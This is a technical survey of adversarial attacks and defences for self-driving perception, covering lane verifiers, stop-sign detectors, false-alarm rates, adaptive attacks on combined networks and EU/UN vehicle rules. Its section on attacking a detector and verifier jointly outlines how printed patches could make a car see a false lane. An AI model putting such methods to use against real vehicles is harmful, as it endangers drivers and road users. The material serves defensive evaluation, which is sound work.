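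Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and immune to attacks smaller than $r$. It picks the class that has the possible image nearest to the input. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's choice does not change. They therefore call the trade-off "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods.

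The proof does not provide a way to train such a classifier, because nobody has a list of every possible image in each class. On photographs of house numbers, normal training gave 95.9% clean accuracy and 2.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 91.7% and 54.2%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that rewards stable answers when an image changes slightly, gave the best balance when combined with dropout during training, at 94.1% and 62.4%. This supports Yang and colleagues, because better training improved robustness and reduced the loss of clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was still 1.8 points lower than with normal training.

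Their reply also covers only small changes to every pixel. If a sticker hides the digits on two speed limit signs that are otherwise identical, no training can teach a model to tell them apart, so the conflict is real for that kind of attack.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones. Where the two had exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained networks lost an average of 4.0 to 14.0 points of clean accuracy, depending on the benchmark. None of the four benchmarks used road images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as hard to handle, although extra unlabelled training data and other methods have reduced it.

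Some of the missing robustness may be impossible to recover. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) correctly classified 73.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and people also misclassified many of the images it got wrong.

### False alarms by the hour

The lane verifier's standard setting rejects about 5% of real lines. At 27 frames a second and two lines per frame, it makes 194,400 checks an hour, so it would flag about 9,700 real lines an hour. A setting that rejects only 1% would still flag about 1,900 an hour, and Xu and colleagues found that this setting missed half of the false lines from their adaptive bounded attack.

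Almost none of these flags would come from an attack. If $\pi$ is the share of checked lines that are fake, $d$ the share of fakes detected and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If one line in a million is fake and each attack affects both lines for 2.5 seconds, there is one attack in about 700 hours of driving, which is surely far more than ordinary drivers face. Even at that rate, with a detection rate of $d = 0.902$ and a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.05$, only one flag in about 55,000 is correct. Perfect detection would improve this only to one in 50,000, because it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

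If errors are independent, requiring five flags in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 17 hours. The delay is less than 0.2 seconds, during which the road patch would move the car only a centimetre or two, by the rough cubic estimate given earlier.

But a line that is worn in one frame is still worn in the next, so false flags tend to repeat. Suppose the overall rate stays at 5%, but a real line flagged in one frame has a 90% chance of being flagged in the next. Flags then come in runs, about 970 an hour. Since 0.9⁴ is 66%, about 640 of these runs last at least five frames, so the rule would still raise more than ten false alarms a minute. Reducing that to one an hour would mean waiting for about 67 flags in a row, which takes 2.5 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds the dirty road patch needed to push the car to the line.

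The 90% figure is invented, and nobody has published the actual figure for the lane verifier. A carmaker could measure it by applying the verifier to recordings of ordinary drives and counting the runs.

AdROD's on-demand version runs extra detectors when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In tests on real video, Wu and colleagues varied how many frames it waited before doing so. Waiting one frame gave an attack success rate of 3.3%, but the defence also activated almost every time an ordinary detection error made an object disappear briefly. The attack success rate rose to 5.8% with a three-frame wait and 7.9% with five. Wu and colleagues chose three frames, but they do not report false activations per hour.

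### What to do after an alarm

How much harm a false alarm causes depends on what the car does next. AdROD responds to an alarm only by using more computing time on the next few frames, which is harmless if the computer can keep up. A car that braked hard after each alarm would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

After a lane alarm, the car could ignore the suspect line and steer by the other one, or by the path it was following just before. The earlier path soon becomes useless on a bend. At 27 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that went straight would be 0.18 m off course after half a second and 0.73 m after one second, which is almost enough to reach the line on a highway. Keeping the last steering angle would work better, unless the attack had already affected it.

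Warning the driver is sensible but may be too slow by itself, since an average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react. In the meantime, the car would have to slow gently and hold a believable path. If the evidence stayed inconsistent, it could stop in its lane, as LD³ does, but that is dangerous on a busy road.

An automatic stop also lets an attacker block a road with a pattern that sets off the alarm, without having to create a convincing false lane. The car should therefore probably respond to an alarm from one check with mild caution, and stop only when separate kinds of evidence agree.

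### Independent of the network, but not of the attacker

"Model-agnostic" describes what the defender needs to know about the network. It does not limit what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows both parts can treat a filter $g$ and a network $f$ as one larger network, $f(g(x))$. If the defence is a separate checker, the attacker can look for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{network}(x') + \lambda\, L_{checker}(x'),$$

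where each loss is small when that part gives the answer the attacker wants.

The earlier linear example shows what the extra check achieves. Suppose a lane detector and a verifier each multiply 10,000 pixels by weights of size 0.05, and the signs of the two sets of weights are unrelated. On bare asphalt, the detector's "no line" score is +3 and the verifier's "fake" score is +1.5. Changing every pixel by 0.01 could lower either score by 5. For about half the pixels, the same change lowers both scores, by 2.5 each. If the attacker uses 3,250 of the other pixels against the detector and 1,750 against the verifier, the scores fall by 3.25 and 1.75 in total. Both end at −0.25, so both networks accept a line that does not exist. The verifier makes the attack harder, and it would have stopped any attack of this size if its score had started above 2.

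Published defences have a discouraging record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the information an attack normally follows but did not make the network much more robust. Bit-depth reduction has the same effect, and an attacker can often get round it with BPDA.

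By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed defences tested them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system where possible, including any preprocessing, and keeping the attack simple. They also warn that a complicated defence may depend on one weak part, which an attacker can target.

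By these standards, the adaptive tests of the lane verifier, RLID and seven-frame voting are incomplete, because none clearly attacked the whole system at once. PatchCleanser does not need such a test where its proof applies.

The thirteen broken defences were not designed for lane detection or sign recognition, and their attackers could edit pixels directly. A printed patch has to work under changing light and viewing angles, which helps the defender somewhat. Comparison with a map also differs from a second check on the same image, because the attacker has to falsify the map or the car's position separately, which no pattern of pixels can do.

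### Changing the network instead

Adversarial training adds no running time and was the most effective defence in Wu and colleagues' tests on stop signs, but its effectiveness depends on the attacks used in training. When a detector was trained on patched stop signs, 61% of patch attacks on cars succeeded. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a detector trained on RP2 stickers had an mAP50 of 41% under FGSM, below the original detector's 73%. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) report that adversarially trained sign classifiers had a robustness against shadows of only 25% on GTSRB and 40% on LISA.

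Retraining on attacks can also cause large errors in unexpected conditions. Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's network on a mixture of attacks, which cut its average distance error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 m to 5.8 m for cars within 20 m. But at 60 to 80 m, the retrained network underestimated distances by an average of 43 m when the images contained mild random noise, compared with an error of 0.14 m for the original network.

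AdROD is trained only on clean images, to avoid learning particular attacks. A second network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, producing ten slightly different detectors for each frame. Each detector also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image differently. A patch that hides a sign from one detector may fail against another, and strong disagreement between them helps to reveal the hidden sign.

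In an outdoor test with a printed SysAdv patch, the undefended detector missed the stop sign in every frame between 8 and 4 m from the sign. Averaged over the approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD running continuously and 5.8% with the on-demand version. AdROD was less effective on a vehicle in a third-party security challenge, where it reduced the success rate of the patch designed at higher resolution from 76% to between 31% and 35%. In a driving simulator, neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h.

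Running all ten detectors limits the Jetson to 5.4 frames a second. The on-demand version adds 3% to the running time when nothing is wrong and averages 13.9 frames a second under attack. However, this version can detect that an object has vanished only if it has already detected the object at least once. Neither version addresses false signs.

Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew everything except the random numbers. The success rate rose only from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. But a patch designed against ten sample detectors instead of two did worse even on the undefended detector, where its success rate fell from 62% to 22%. More samples should represent the defence better, so the search may have got stuck, and a better search might find a more effective patch.

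The 2026 distillation method, LAMDA, uses a vision-language model to describe each type of sign in words, and trains the sign classifier to bring its features for an image closer to the matching description. A second training term encourages similar scores for signs with similar names. The car doesn't need the language model, so the method adds no running time.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Normal training | LAMDA |
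|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | None | 96.0% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | Shadow | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | RP2 | 50.4% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-34, LISA | Projected light | 42.3% | 55.5% |

LAMDA improved accuracy under every attack tested, on four networks and both datasets, and lowered clean accuracy in only one of eight cases, by 0.2 points. On photographs of a real sign with printed RP2 stickers, it raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16. Some robustness can therefore come without a loss of clean accuracy. Part of the clean gain probably reflects a weak starting point, though, since Saxena and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-50 reached 99.2% on GTSRB signs. The attacks were also built against other networks, and the LAMDA researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work. With LAMDA, ResNet-18 still misclassified about a quarter of the shadowed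 signs.

### What the rules require

Current vehicle rules treat ordinary recognition and resistance to attack separately. EU Delegated Regulation 2021/1958, on intelligent speed assistance, requires new cars to inform the driver of the speed limit, using a camera, a map or both. The system must be right for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, which does not include adversarial signs. A defence that lowers clean accuracy by a few percentage points might therefore still be legal, although accuracy on sign images does not translate directly into the share of the distance for which the system is right.

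UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions. The system must keep the car in its lane and hand control back to the driver when it can no longer handle the situation. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², the rate LD³ uses. The regulation refers to UN Regulation 155 for cyberattacks. Other rules cover ordinary lane centring, where the driver supervises throughout.

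Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess security risks, protect against them, test the protection and monitor vehicles for attacks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A patch on the road arguably fits that description, but the regulation does not mention adversarial patches or set a maximum attack success rate. A carmaker therefore has to decide which patches to test, how strong an adaptive attack to use and how many false alarms to accept, and convince the approval authority that those choices are adequate.
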